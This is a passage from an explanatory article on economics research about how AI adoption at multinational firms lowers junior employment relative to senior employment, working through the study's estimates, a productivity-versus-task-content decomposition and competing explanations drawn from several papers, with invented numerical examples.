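A fall in the junior share from 29% to 27.1% is 1.9 percentage points, or 6.6% of the original share (1.9 ÷ 29 = 0.066). Writing that the share "fell 1.9%" would understate the change by more than two-thirds, because a 1.9% fall would take it from 29% to only 28.4%.

In the example above, the affiliate has only nine fewer juniors, because most of the 1.9-point fall in the junior share comes from growth in total employment. The fall would mean 19 lost junior jobs per 1,000 employees only if total employment had stayed the same, with 19 seniors replacing 19 juniors.

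### How certain is each half?

The fall in the junior share is the study's most secure result, as expected, because changes in an affiliate's overall business affect the share less than they affect headcount. For example, an affiliate that wins a large contract might employ 10% more juniors and 10% more seniors, which raises its headcount but leaves its junior share the same. Such changes add more noise to estimates of employment than to estimates of the share, so a study can find a clear fall in the junior share but only suggestive evidence that total employment grew.

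But the same cancellation makes it hard to divide the fall between juniors and seniors. Suppose adopters' affiliates would have grown slightly faster or slower than the controls even without AI, by the same percentage in both groups. The true effects of AI would then differ from the published ones, although the fall in the share would not:

| Growth of adopters relative to controls without AI | Effect on seniors | Effect on juniors | Effect on total | Effect on junior share |
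|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | +6.7% | −3.0% | +3.9% | −1.9 points |
| 3% faster | +3.6% | −5.8% | +0.9% | −1.9 points |
| 3% slower | +10.0% | 0.0% | +7.1% | −1.9 points |

If adopters would have grown 3% faster anyway, most of the fall in the junior share would come from AI reducing junior employment, the opposite of what the abstract reports. If they would have grown 3% slower, AI would have had no effect on the number of juniors. A 3% difference over three years is only 1% a year, which could easily go undetected in a check of earlier trends.

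Faster growth among adopters seems the more likely error, because companies that adopt new technology early tend to be expanding already. The instrument and controls should remove much of that difference, but they would have to remove nearly all of it for the split between juniors and seniors to be reliable. The claim that the junior share fell is therefore more secure than the claim that senior growth explains most of the fall, although the abstract states both with little hedging.

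Chandar and Klein Teeselink hedge more about juniors' occupations, writing that "our point estimates suggest" a shift away from those exposed to AI. A point estimate is the best guess from the data, without its margin of error. Economists typically use this phrase when the margin is wide enough to include zero. For example, an estimate of −3% with a margin of four points either way gives a range from −7% to +1%. That would be weak evidence of a loss, but not evidence that juniors are unaffected, because a 6% loss and no loss are both three points from the estimate and fit the data equally well.

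In the sentence that Bloomberg quotes from the paper, AI is "labor saving for junior workers" and labor expanding for seniors, with no such hedge on either claim. Both claims match the direction of the estimates, but the evidence for the junior one is weaker. For exposed occupations, "labor expanding for seniors, and probably labor saving for juniors" would be closer to the abstract.

The junior share fell, which shows that junior and senior employment diverged, even though the evidence about juniors alone is weak. It is unclear whether junior employment at adopting firms fell only relative to senior employment there, or also relative to junior employment at the control affiliates. This matters to graduates looking for work, because only in the second case are there fewer junior posts than there would have been without AI.

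Publicity for the study has also made the growth in total employment seem more certain than it is. King's College London wrote in the summary of its news item that employment "increases" when firms adopt AI, and added "globally" in the headline. But the estimate compares adopters' affiliates with other affiliates, so even a precise estimate would not establish a worldwide increase.

### Which occupations gained and lost?

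The study finds that the mix of senior jobs at adopters shifted toward occupations exposed to AI, so senior employment must have grown by more than the 6.7% average in those occupations and by less in others. By the same reasoning, if juniors did shift away from exposed occupations, their employment there fell by more than 3%.

An invented example shows how large the differences could be. Suppose half of the seniors and half of the juniors work in exposed occupations:

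| | Exposed occupations | Other occupations | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors | +10% | +3.4% | +6.7% |
| Juniors | −6% | 0% | −3% |

In this example, the share of seniors in exposed occupations rises from 50% to 51.5%, and the share of juniors in them falls from 50% to 48.5%. These shifts are small, but within the exposed occupations, senior and junior employment growth differ by 16 percentage points. Averages for the whole workforce would hide much of the change for workers such as junior programmers or translators.

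However, employment can shift away from an occupation without falling in it. If junior employment had risen by 1% in exposed occupations and by 5% in others, juniors would have shifted away from exposed work while gaining jobs in both. The overall estimate of −3% makes that unlikely here, but that estimate is uncertain.

Computer and mathematical occupations, which include programmers, data scientists and statisticians, are among the most exposed to AI. Bloomberg reports that employment in them "increased by 0.8 percentage points" at companies that adopted AI. Because the figure is in percentage points, it most likely refers to their share of the workforce, not to growth in the number of these jobs. If an affiliate's total employment grew by 3.9% and the share rose from 20% to 20.8%, it would have about 8% more computer and mathematical jobs. If the share rose from 5% to 5.8%, it would have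 about 21% more.

This counts against the idea that companies adopting AI need fewer technical staff overall. But the number of added employees may be small. An affiliate with 500 employees, 100 of them in computer and mathematical roles, would need only five more in those roles to raise the share from 20% to 20.8%. Some of them may install the AI tools, connect them to company data and keep them running. Demand for that work could fade once the systems are in place, or continue for as long as companies keep buying new ones.

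Growth in an occupation can also hide a loss of junior jobs within it. Bloomberg notes that computer and mathematical roles shifted toward senior workers too. The affiliate in the example might have gained its five employees by adding eight senior engineers and losing three junior ones. If it started with 30 juniors among its 100 technical staff, it now has 27 among 105. Its technical employment would have grown by 5% while its junior posts fell by 10%.

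### Did the pattern appear in every country?

Bloomberg reports a shift away from juniors in "numerous countries", including Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the UK. These three differ greatly in income, industry and employment law, so the shift is hard to attribute to one country's recession or to the layoffs at American technology companies after the pandemic.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many countries "numerous" means. If AI had no effect, the junior share would still fall by chance in about 20 of the 41 countries. If each country's result were independent, the probability of a fall in 30 or more by chance would be below 1%. But the results are not fully independent, because one multinational can have affiliates in many countries. For example, a bank that reorganizes its offices in São Paulo, Riyadh and London affects three national results through a single decision.

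Estimates for single countries are also less precise than the overall figure. Testing 41 countries separately at the usual 5% threshold should produce about two apparently significant results even if there is no real effect in any of them. The three named countries are therefore better treated as examples of a broad pattern than as separate evidence for it. The junior share can also fall for different reasons in different countries, since affiliates in one might have added seniors while those in another might have cut juniors.

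Chandar and Klein Teeselink write, as quoted by Bloomberg, that junior losses "run somewhat deeper in richer and more digitized economies". For example, an average loss of 3% could reflect losses of 4% in the richer half of the sample and 2% in the poorer half. Such a gap is harder to establish than the average, because if researchers split a sample into two equal, independent halves, the margin of error on the difference between them is twice the margin on the overall average. The average junior loss is already uncertain, so the difference between rich and poor countries is probably more uncertain unless it is large, and the word "somewhat" suggests it isn't.

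The direction of the difference makes sense because in a highly digitized economy, more of the junior work consists of handling text, data and code that a language model can process, and higher wages give employers more to gain from automating it. But richer countries tend to be more digitized, so it is hard to separate the effect of wages from that of technology.

Data quality could also make the estimated losses in poorer countries look smaller than they really are, if employment records there miss more junior workers or record their departures late. The study's focus on multinationals may instead understate the gap between rich and poor countries. A foreign bank's office in a poorer country probably has better software and more digital records than most local employers, so the gap could be wider among domestic firms.

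## How can one technology lower demand for juniors and raise it for seniors?

In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink explain the divergence with a model that splits the effect of AI adoption in two. The first part is a productivity effect shared across the firm. If AI lets a company produce more cheaply and sell more, it needs more workers of every type. The second part is a change in task content, which differs by type of worker and depends on the work AI takes away from each group or adds to it. A growing firm can therefore need fewer juniors if the work they lose to AI outweighs the work they gain from growth.

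### Production as a set of tasks

The model follows an approach that the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor set out in 2011 and that Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo extended to automation in 2018. They list the tasks a firm must do and work out who or what does each most cheaply, rather than treating production as a mixture of labor and machinery.

Suppose seniors in an insurance office are faster than juniors at everything but cost twice as much per hour. Juniors check claim forms, because seniors are only 1.2 times as fast at it, while seniors settle disputed claims, because they are three times as fast. The cutoff is where a senior is exactly twice as fast. The model in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses the same rule, with juniors doing every task below a certain complexity and seniors doing the rest.

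AI can redraw this division by automating tasks, by creating new ones and by moving tasks from one group to the other. In this invented week at the office, all three happen, and then lower costs bring in more business:

| | Junior hours | Senior hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 400 | 600 |
| AI takes over part of the form-checking | −20 | 0 |
| Seniors start auditing the AI's decisions | 0 | +12 |
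| Seniors draft their own letters with AI instead of asking juniors | −7 | +3 |
| The office handles 4% more claims | +15 | +25 |
| After AI | 388 | 640 |

Junior hours fall by 3% and senior hours rise by 6.7%, matching the figures Business Standard reported for the 41-country study. The first three changes count as task content because they affect the two groups differently. The last is the productivity effect because it raises demand for both groups by the same percentage.

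AI can also shift tasks from seniors to juniors. Suppose a senior earns twice as much as a junior but settles simple disputes 2.2 times as fast, so it is slightly cheaper to give them to the senior. If AI makes juniors 30% faster at this and seniors 10% faster, the senior's advantage shrinks to 2.2 × 1.1 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.9 times, and the office saves money by giving simple disputes to juniors. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, this kind of reassignment is the only force that raises demand for juniors. It is strong when there are many tasks that cost about the same whether a junior or a senior does them, and weak when seniors' advantage rises steeply with complexity.

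Automating a task can lower or raise demand for the people who used to do it. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, contrast automatic telephone switching, which replaced nearly everything an operator did, with a tool that handles academics' expense reports. The tool gives academics more time for research and teaching, which may make them more worth hiring.

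Researchers measured how exposed occupations were to new technology by matching the text of patents to descriptions of what American workers did in each decade since 1850. Employment grew more slowly in occupations whose tasks were more exposed on average. Among occupations with the same average exposure, employment grew faster where the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. The youngest people already working in an occupation gained most from this concentration. The task approach therefore doesn't imply that new technology must hurt juniors, since the effect depends on how much of their job the technology covers.

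The same study offers some historical support for a shared productivity effect. When patenting relevant to an industry accelerated, employment tended to rise across all occupations in that industry, including those whose tasks had changed little.

### Why faster juniors can mean fewer juniors

In most experiments, generative AI helps inexperienced workers more than experienced ones. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a study of customer support in which AI assistance raised productivity by about 14% on average, with the largest gains among novices. These results are compatible with employers wanting fewer novices, because an experiment usually gives everyone a fixed task and measures how well they do it. It can't show whether an employer would still give that task to a person, or how many people the employer would need.

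*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes this as a possible "productivity paradox": AI can complement each junior worker while reducing the number of juniors a firm needs for the same output. Hosseini and Lichtinger work out when that happens. For a task that juniors keep, their model gives

junior hours after AI ÷ junior hours before AI = *c*^σ × (1 + δ)^(σ − 1)

where δ is the increase in juniors' productivity at the task and *c* is the firm's new cost per unit of output, as a fraction of the old cost. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, measures how easily the firm can do more of one task and less of another. It is low in the insurance office, because every claim needs both a check and a decision, and extra checks are no substitute for deciding.

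If AI makes juniors 25% more productive and cuts the firm's unit cost by 10%, the formula gives these results for different values of σ:

| σ | Junior hours on the tasks they keep |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −15% |
| 1 | −10% |
| 2 | +1% |

The office needs a nearly fixed amount of each task when one can't easily replace another, so juniors who work faster finish that amount in fewer hours. If tasks can easily replace one another, the office shifts toward the ones juniors now do at lower cost, which can make up for the hours saved.

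These figures assume that the firm's output stays the same. Hosseini and Lichtinger made that assumption to isolate the mix of juniors and seniors, and they note that it leaves out growth at firms that adopt AI. Such growth can reverse the fall in junior hours. If the firm passes its whole 10% saving on to customers and the elasticity of demand is 2, sales rise by about 23%. With σ at 0.5, junior hours on these tasks would then be 5% higher than before AI, instead of 15% lower.

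The two papers therefore use "productivity effect" to mean nearly opposite things. Hosseini and Lichtinger mean the change in hours per remaining task at constant output, which is usually negative, while Chandar and Klein Teeselink mean a change that all of the firm's workers share. Economists also disagree about where new tasks belong. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a paper on labor markets in developing economies, counts them as part of the productivity effect when summarizing Acemoglu and Restrepo's work. In the 41-country study's split, a new task that only seniors do would have to count as senior task content, because juniors don't share in it.

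### The decomposition in numbers

The simplest equation that fits the abstract's description of the model is

change in log employment of type *g* = P + T(*g*)

Here *g* is the type of worker, junior or senior. P is the productivity effect, which is the same for both. T(*g*) is the change in demand for type *g* that comes from its task content. This is a simplified reconstruction, and the paper's full model may contain other terms.

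Economists use logarithms here because changes in them add up exactly, while percentages don't: a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves a firm 1% smaller than it was. A change of one log point is close to 1% as long as changes are small. The reported 6.7% rise in senior employment is 6.5 log points, and the 3% fall in junior employment is −3.0 log points. So

6.5 = P + T(senior)

−3.0 = P + T(junior)

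There are two equations and three unknowns. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes P and leaves T(senior) − T(junior) = 9.5. AI must therefore have shifted task content toward seniors by 9.5 points relative to juniors, whatever the productivity effect was. But these numbers can't show how much of that gap comes from seniors gaining work and how much from juniors losing it:

| P | T(senior) | T(junior) | Average T, if 29% of workers are junior |
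|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6.5 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| 2 | +4.5 | −5.0 | +1.7 |
| 5 | +1.5 | −8.0 | −1.3 |
| 8 | −1.5 | −11.0 | −4.3 |

Growth in senior employment does not prove that AI complements senior work, because the firm's expansion can also cause it. If P is 2, AI has given seniors a lot of extra work and taken slightly more away from juniors, relative to the size of each group. If P is 5, AI has given seniors little extra work, and most of their growth comes from the firm's expansion. If P is 8, AI has reduced the task content of both groups, and senior employment has grown only because the firm expanded faster than AI took over seniors' tasks.

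For juniors, a larger P means that AI has replaced more of their work and that the firm's growth has offset more of the loss. At a P of 5, junior employment falls by 3 points, although task changes alone would have cut it by 8. If growth stopped while AI kept taking over junior tasks, junior employment would fall much faster.

The last column uses the assumed junior share of 29% from the earlier example of an affiliate with 1,000 employees. When P is below about 3.7, AI adds more work for seniors than it takes from juniors, so people gain tasks overall. Above that value, people lose tasks overall, and total employment grows only because the firm produces more.

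If adopters grew faster for reasons other than AI, neither the 9.5-point gap nor the fall in the junior share would change. P is much harder to estimate, because that extra growth looks exactly like a productivity effect.

### How can researchers find P?

Economists can't determine P from employment by seniority without a further assumption. They have a few to choose from, but Chandar and Klein Teeselink do not state theirs in the abstract.

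Since the study separates occupations by exposure, the most natural way to estimate P is to find workers whose tasks AI barely changes. Drivers and receptionists at the insurance company might qualify. If their task content is constant, their T is zero, and any change in their employment relative to controls must come from P. If adopters employ 2% more drivers than they would have without AI, P is about 2, and the values for juniors and seniors follow.

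Subtracting the drivers' employment growth from the junior and senior figures also removes growth unrelated to AI. Suppose adopters would have grown 3 points faster than the controls even without AI, and the true productivity effect, P, is 2 points. The drivers' employment then grows by 5 points, which overstates the productivity effect. But subtracting 5 removes both the productivity effect and the unrelated growth, so the estimates of task content, −8.0 for juniors and +1.5 for seniors, are correct.

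The method fails if AI changes the supposedly unaffected jobs too. In the earlier invented example, senior employment outside exposed occupations grew by 3.4% and junior employment there did not change. The senior figure implies a P of 3.3 and the junior figure implies a P of zero, but the firm has only one P, so the task content of at least one of these groups must have changed. This can happen even in jobs with low exposure scores. For example, a site manager whose own tasks AI cannot do may still start supervising new software. Comparing several unexposed groups is a good way to check for such changes, although small groups would give imprecise estimates.

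Another option is to assume that tasks only move between juniors and seniors, with none going to AI and no new ones appearing. The average T is then zero, and P is about 3.7. This assumption is strange for a study of automation, but the result is a useful benchmark.

Researchers with sales data could measure a firm's expansion directly. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses data on each seller's AI use and monthly sales from a large Chinese e-commerce platform. Among small sellers, adopting the platform's AI tools raised sales by 51.6%, mainly because orders rose by 47.0%. Staff time per order fell. If it fell by 20%, for example, total staff time would still rise by about 18%, because 1.47 × 0.8 = 1.18. These sellers are far smaller than a typical multinational, and the platform's AI tools were built on data that no single seller had, so their growth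 can't be used to estimate P in the 41-country study. But the example shows how sales data can help researchers tell whether a firm that needs less labor per order also needs less labor in total.

Sales figures would be harder to use for foreign affiliates because many of them work mainly for other parts of their own company, and the company can set the price of that work for tax or accounting reasons.

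Schmidt and colleagues face a similar problem, which economists call the "missing intercept", in their historical study. They compare occupations and industries within the same period, so any effect of technology that raises employment everywhere cancels out, just as P does when one subtracts the effect on juniors from the effect on seniors. The control affiliates in the 41-country study make it possible to estimate AI's total effect on each group, but not to divide that effect between P and T.

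### How large were the productivity gains?

Chandar and Klein Teeselink say their decomposition provides "suggestive evidence of modest productivity gains from AI adoption". They also use "suggestive" for the growth in total employment, as one would expect if both estimates depend on how adopters grew overall.

A modest P would support the view that AI adds to the work firms want seniors to do. If P is below 6.5, T(senior) is positive, so the firm's expansion cannot account for all of the growth in senior employment. A modest P would also imply a smaller loss of junior tasks than a larger P would. The evidence is only suggestive, so both conclusions are less certain than the 9.5-point gap.

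Large gains on individual tasks may add up to only a small gain for the firm. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied software development at 718 firms, using records of code changes, project tickets and calendar events. AI coding assistants and AI agents both made coding more productive, but output and employment changed by less than the productivity gains would suggest. With agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and more of the code needed revision.

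Suppose a software update takes 100 hours: 40 of coding, 20 of review and 40 of planning and testing. If AI halves the coding time, the total falls to 80 hours. If review then takes 50% longer, the total rises to 90, a saving of only 10% on the whole update. If seniors usually do the ten extra hours of review, the bottleneck that holds down P also raises T(senior).

Other studies differ on how far growth makes up for lost tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues studied earlier uses of AI from between 2010 and 2023. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger's summary of that study, demand for labor fell in more exposed work, but productivity gains led firms to expand employment elsewhere, and total headcount changed little. In Denmark, Bonin and colleagues found that by late 2025, firms that adopted AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further behind their previous employment path than non-adopters had.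 In terms of the equation, either AI removed more work at those firms than their growth restored, or P was negative.

### What would prices and wages add?

Even an exact value for P would not reveal how much more productive a firm had become. P measures a change in demand for workers, which depends on customers as well as on technology. If AI makes all workers equally more productive, wages stay the same and the firm passes on the whole saving, then

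P ≈ (ε − 1) × productivity gain

where ε is the elasticity of demand. This is the rule from the app builder and the accountants, written for small changes. With an elasticity of 2, a P of 2 points implies a productivity gain of 2%. With an elasticity of 1.2, it implies a gain of 10%. For the accountants, P would be negative. Data on prices and quantities sold would help to tell these cases apart. They would also show whether the firm had cut its prices at all, or had kept the savings as profit.

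Wages help show whether demand has changed, because employment also depends on the supply of workers. If adopters employ more seniors and pay each of them more, their demand for seniors has almost certainly risen. If they employ more seniors at lower pay, experienced people may simply have become easier to hire, perhaps after layoffs elsewhere. Control affiliates in the same country should also find hiring easier after those layoffs, which limits the problem, but adopters may be better placed to recruit the people laid off.

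Wage changes can also distort the gap between juniors and seniors. A slightly richer equation allows firms to replace one group with the other when their relative pay changes:

gap in employment growth = gap in task content − η × change in senior pay relative to junior pay

The elasticity of substitution between juniors and seniors, η, is the percentage by which the ratio of seniors to juniors falls when seniors become 1% more expensive relative to juniors. Suppose adopting AI raises seniors' relative pay by 2%. The true gap in task content is then more than 9.5 points, because higher pay has discouraged firms from employing even more seniors. It is 9.5 + 1 = 10.5 points if the two groups do very different work and η is 0.5, and 9.5 + 6 = 15.5 points if they can easily do each other's jobs and η is 3. If seniors' relative pay falls by 2% instead, the gap is 8.5 points when η is 0.5 and 3.5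 points when η is 3. The 9.5-point figure therefore holds "whatever P is" only if relative pay at adopters moves in line with relative pay at the controls.

The available evidence suggests that this is a reasonable approximation. Bonin and colleagues found that wages at Danish adopters did not respond and that all of the adjustment came through employment. In the November 2025 version of their payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that US employers had adjusted mainly through employment rather than pay. An analysis from the Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, compared wage growth since fall 2022 with AI exposure across 205 occupations and found almost no relationship. Its economists add that if AI were simply automating jobs, both wages and employment should fall, so steady wages are some evidence that AI also complements part of the work.

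Average wages can be misleading when the mix of workers is changing. Suppose juniors at the affiliate with 1,000 employees earn $30,000 and seniors earn $60,000. If AI adoption changes the workforce from 290 juniors and 710 seniors to 281 and 758, average pay rises by about 1% even though nobody has had a raise. Steady average pay in an exposed occupation could also hide a small fall in pay at each level. To use wages in the decomposition, researchers would need to compare juniors with juniors and seniors with seniors, and ideally follow the same people over time.

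## Why would AI replace junior work but not senior work?

Beginners usually gain more from generative AI than experts do, and not only in customer support. In other early experiments that Hosseini and Lichtinger cite, ChatGPT helped people write faster and better, especially weaker writers, and less experienced software developers used an AI coding tool more and benefited more from it. This suggests that firms should want more juniors, because AI brings a lower-paid beginner's work closer to an expert's. Yet junior employment has fallen relative to senior employment at firms that adopt AI.

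### AI does the simplest tasks itself

In the May 2026 version of their paper, Hosseini and Lichtinger argue that AI takes over the simplest tasks, which juniors used to do, and makes juniors faster at the tasks they keep. As a result, a firm needs fewer juniors unless it grows or gives them some of the seniors' work.

For example, suppose each of a law firm's ten juniors spends two days a week searching contracts for unusual clauses and three days drafting letters. An experiment might find that AI makes juniors 30% faster at drafting, which would cut those three days to 2.3. But the firm may also leave the searching entirely to AI. The juniors' combined work would then fall from 50 days a week to 23, enough for about five people.

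If this is happening, tasks that AI can do should be disappearing from postings for junior jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger checked this with 355,013 postings from 1,000 US firms. They used a language model to match each posting to standard task descriptions from the O*NET catalogue, then compared how often each task appeared before and after ChatGPT's release.

At firms that adopted AI, the more exposed a task was to AI, the more its share of junior postings fell relative to non-adopters. The difference between the least and most exposed tasks was 15 to 17%, roughly equivalent to a task going from 20% of postings to 17%. Senior postings showed no such decline. The comparison is within occupations, so a shift in hiring between occupations can't explain the decline in junior postings.

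The evidence is statistically fairly weak. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a junior result this large between 5% and 10% of the time. The difference between juniors and seniors is slightly clearer. Job postings also describe what employers want from new recruits, which may not match what existing staff do. An employer might stop listing "drafts routine letters" because everyone now assumes AI helps with it, even if a junior still does the drafting.

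Hosseini and Lichtinger also checked whether tasks that used to appear mostly in senior postings had started to appear in junior ones, as they should if AI makes juniors better at senior work. They found no sign of this, although the margin of error is too wide to rule out a modest shift.

Data on how people use Claude are consistent with this explanation. Across 387 occupations in the Anthropic Economic Index, people in typically junior occupations handed tasks over to the AI in more than half of the conversations that Hosseini and Lichtinger could classify. The figure was 40% in typically senior occupations, where people more often used Claude to learn, refine their work or check it. But the data compare occupations, so they can't show whether junior and senior people in the same occupation, such as a trainee lawyer and a partner, use AI differently.

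This theory explains the loss of junior work better than the growth in senior employment. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, AI automates only tasks that juniors do. But if tasks can't easily replace one another and output stays the same, demand for seniors also falls slightly, because AI makes them faster too. Growth in output could offset that, but the productivity gains in the 41-country study seem modest, so a full explanation probably also needs a reason for firms to want more senior work.

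### Can AI learn what experience teaches?

One possible reason is that juniors and seniors know different kinds of things. Graduates bring codified knowledge to their first job, which is knowledge written down and taught in classrooms, such as the rules for depreciating a building. Seniors also have tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. An experienced accountant may know, for example, that one client always sends its December invoices in January. Language models learn mainly from text, so they should be better at replacing codified knowledge.

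Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared US occupations by how much they rely on codified and tacit knowledge. They measured codified knowledge by the education a job requires and its use of subjects and activities such as mathematics, law and data analysis. They measured tacit knowledge by required experience, on-the-job training and the use of skills such as mechanical knowledge, resolving conflicts and coaching. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and older workers grew faster in those that rely more on tacit knowledge.

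However, the result for codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant after accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation. This is hard to interpret because the measure of codified knowledge includes required education. AI may be replacing what graduates learned, or something else, such as the disruption of education during the pandemic, may have hurt graduate jobs. The result for tacit knowledge remains significant after the same adjustment. But occupations that rely on mechanical knowledge may be growing for reasons unrelated to AI, so that result doesn't show that AI makes experience more valuable.

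Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard a different comparison as their most direct evidence on the mechanism. Using the Anthropic Economic Index, they separated occupations where AI mostly does the work from those where it mostly helps someone do it. The table shows how much employment growth between November 2022 and June 2026 differed when an occupation scored one standard deviation higher on each measure:

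| Age | AI does the work | AI helps the worker |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 points | +1.6 (not significant) |
| 26–30 | −3.6 points | +1.0 (not significant) |
| 41–49 | −0.8 (not significant) | +2.4 points |
| 50 and over | −0.6 (not significant) | +1.5 points |

Automation is associated with employment losses for young workers, while AI use that complements workers is associated with employment gains for older ones. Newer data from the Index show a similar pattern. The gains are much smaller than the losses. The comparison is also descriptive, so other differences between the occupations could explain the pattern.

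Two other findings fit this explanation less well. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers as old as 30. People learn many of these jobs mainly by doing them, so if tacit knowledge protects workers, experience should help at least as much there as in graduate jobs. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that the decline in junior employment was largest among graduates of mid-ranked universities and smaller among those from the most and least prestigious ones. A simple theory in which AI replaces formal learning doesn't predict that pattern.

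### Who handles the difficult cases?

Seniors could also become more valuable because of their place in the organization. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) explains why firms have layers. Training everyone to solve every problem would be wasteful, so most workers learn to handle the common, easy problems and pass the rest to specialists.

Consider an invented tax advice firm that receives 1,000 questions a week. Juniors answer the 900 routine ones in 20 minutes each, which takes 300 hours. Seniors spend an hour on each of the other 100. The firm then lets AI answer 600 of the routine questions by itself, and seniors spend ten minutes checking one in ten of its answers. Cheaper advice also attracts 30% more questions of every kind:

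| | Junior hours | Senior hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 300 | 100 |
| AI answers 600 routine questions | 100 | 100 |
| Seniors check 60 of the answers | 100 | 110 |
| The firm receives 30% more questions | 130 | 143 |

Juniors lose more than half their hours, while seniors work 43% more because the extra business brings more hard questions and more answers to check.

But AI could just as well reduce the need for seniors. If juniors used it as an adviser, they might solve half of the hard questions themselves, and the seniors' original 100 hours would fall to 50. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares these possibilities in a model of a whole economy. In the model, AI that can only advise people benefits the least knowledgeable most, because it gives them answers they would otherwise have to get from an expert. AI that can also work autonomously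 mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, and it leads to higher total output.

The early experiments mostly gave people an assistant, while firms can also let AI do some jobs without a junior. This difference could reconcile the experiments with the later employment data. The study of software development at 718 firms offers some support, since code review, which is often senior work, became a bottleneck once AI agents wrote more of the code.

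However, many of the companies in the 41-country study adopted AI when it was mainly a chat window or a coding assistant, and the model implies that such tools should favor less knowledgeable workers. Firms may have used even these tools to take whole tasks away from juniors. The model also describes who benefits across an economy rather than whom a single firm employs.

Earlier forms of AI seem to have had the opposite effect on hierarchies. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* used resumes and job postings to study firms that invested in AI. The junior share of their workforce rose, while the shares of middle managers and senior staff fell, possibly because software for prediction and data analysis let juniors make decisions they used to refer to more senior staff. Whether AI makes a firm more senior probably depends on whether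 the firm uses it mainly to answer juniors' questions or to do juniors' work, and on whether AI remains worse than seniors at difficult cases.

### Hiring is easier to cut than staff

A firm that wants fewer employees can lay people off, which is expensive and unpopular, or stop replacing those who leave. Hiring less affects juniors more, even if AI has nothing to do with their work, because new hires are disproportionately junior. At the AI-adopting firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, juniors made up about 41% of employees but half of new hires.

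Suppose a firm has 410 juniors and 590 seniors and normally replaces 50 of each every year. If it halves all hiring for a year, it ends up with 25 fewer of each, a fall of 6.1% for juniors but only 4.2% for seniors.

Firms may also cut hiring before AI can do the work. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, reducing hiring today helps a firm avoid layoffs later. Such early cuts would explain why junior employment at adopters began to fall in early 2023, only months after ChatGPT's release. Executives were paying attention to AI, as mentions of it in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023.

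However, that comparison counts a firm as an adopter from the start if it advertised for someone to implement generative AI at any time up to March 2025. Many of these firms had not yet posted such an ad when the decline began. Their managers may have been preparing for AI, or something else may have changed at this kind of firm in early 2023. Hosseini and Lichtinger say they can't directly test the role of expectations with their data.

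The evidence that firms adjusted through hiring is stronger. After early 2023, adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter relative to non-adopters, while junior departures fell by about one. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in hiring as an 80% reduction, but their baseline, an average of about five junior hires per firm, appears to include the much smaller non-adopters. Adopters made about 30 hires per quarter, roughly half of them junior, so the drop is closer to 25% of their own junior hiring.

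In the payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no sign that departures explain the losses among young workers. Young people in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much as those in the least exposed ones. In Denmark, Bonin and colleagues found that hiring at employers that had adopted AI was 25% below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7% below in others. A general hiring freeze wouldn't produce such a large gap unless exposed occupations relied more on new recruits.

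Hiring costs can therefore explain why firms have fewer juniors without many layoffs and why the change came quickly, but not why adopters would have more seniors than similar firms. Firms that save money by employing fewer juniors might spend it on experienced staff, but only if they had some other reason to want them.

### Do firms need seniors to introduce AI?

Firms that adopt AI need people to choose the tools, connect them to the company's data, write rules for their use and train colleagues. They will often want experienced people for this, so senior employment could rise even if AI didn't make ordinary senior work more valuable.

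*Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) found that US firms with more technical and managerial skills adopted generative AI faster than other firms for which it could be equally useful. Firms that took up remote work during the pandemic had hired more people with these skills. A 10-percentage-point increase in the remote share of a firm's hiring raised the share of its job postings that mentioned generative AI by 0.4 percentage points two years later.

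This supports the idea that experienced staff help firms adopt AI, but it also suggests that some firms hired them for other reasons before adopting it. The 41-country study probably relies on parent companies' decisions to adopt AI, in which case such hiring should affect its results less.

Hosseini and Lichtinger's data allow a rough estimate of how many senior employees firms might need to introduce AI. They found 131,845 postings for people to implement generative AI, or about 13 for each adopter. The average adopter had 546 employees, about 320 of them senior. If every posting had led to a new senior employee who stayed, senior employment would have grown by about 4%. The true figure is probably much lower, because firms repost vacancies, fail to fill some of them and give some of the jobs to juniors.

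On this estimate, such specialists could account for part of the 6.7% growth in the 41-country study, but probably not most of it. They may also be less common at foreign affiliates, since a multinational can do much of this work at head office. But the count leaves out managers who spend only part of their time introducing AI, and firms may hire more managers to free up that time. Business Standard reported a shift toward seniors in computer and mathematical roles, which fits this explanation but could also have happened because AI made experienced programmers more valuable.

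If introducing AI is the main reason, the growth in senior employment may be temporary.

### Promotions and new job titles

Firms can also gain senior employees by promoting juniors. If AI lets juniors take on harder work sooner, some promotions will reflect a real change in their work. Others may be a way to keep good employees when the firm has stopped hiring.

In Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, the promotion rate for juniors rose only slightly at adopters. In a typical quarter before 2023, about 8.2 out of every 1,000 juniors were promoted, and adoption added about 0.3. For the earlier example of an affiliate with 290 juniors, that would mean about one more promotion in three years. The affiliate has 48 more seniors than it would have had without AI, so if its promotions changed by a similar amount, nearly all of those seniors must have come from outside or stayed when they would otherwise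 have left.

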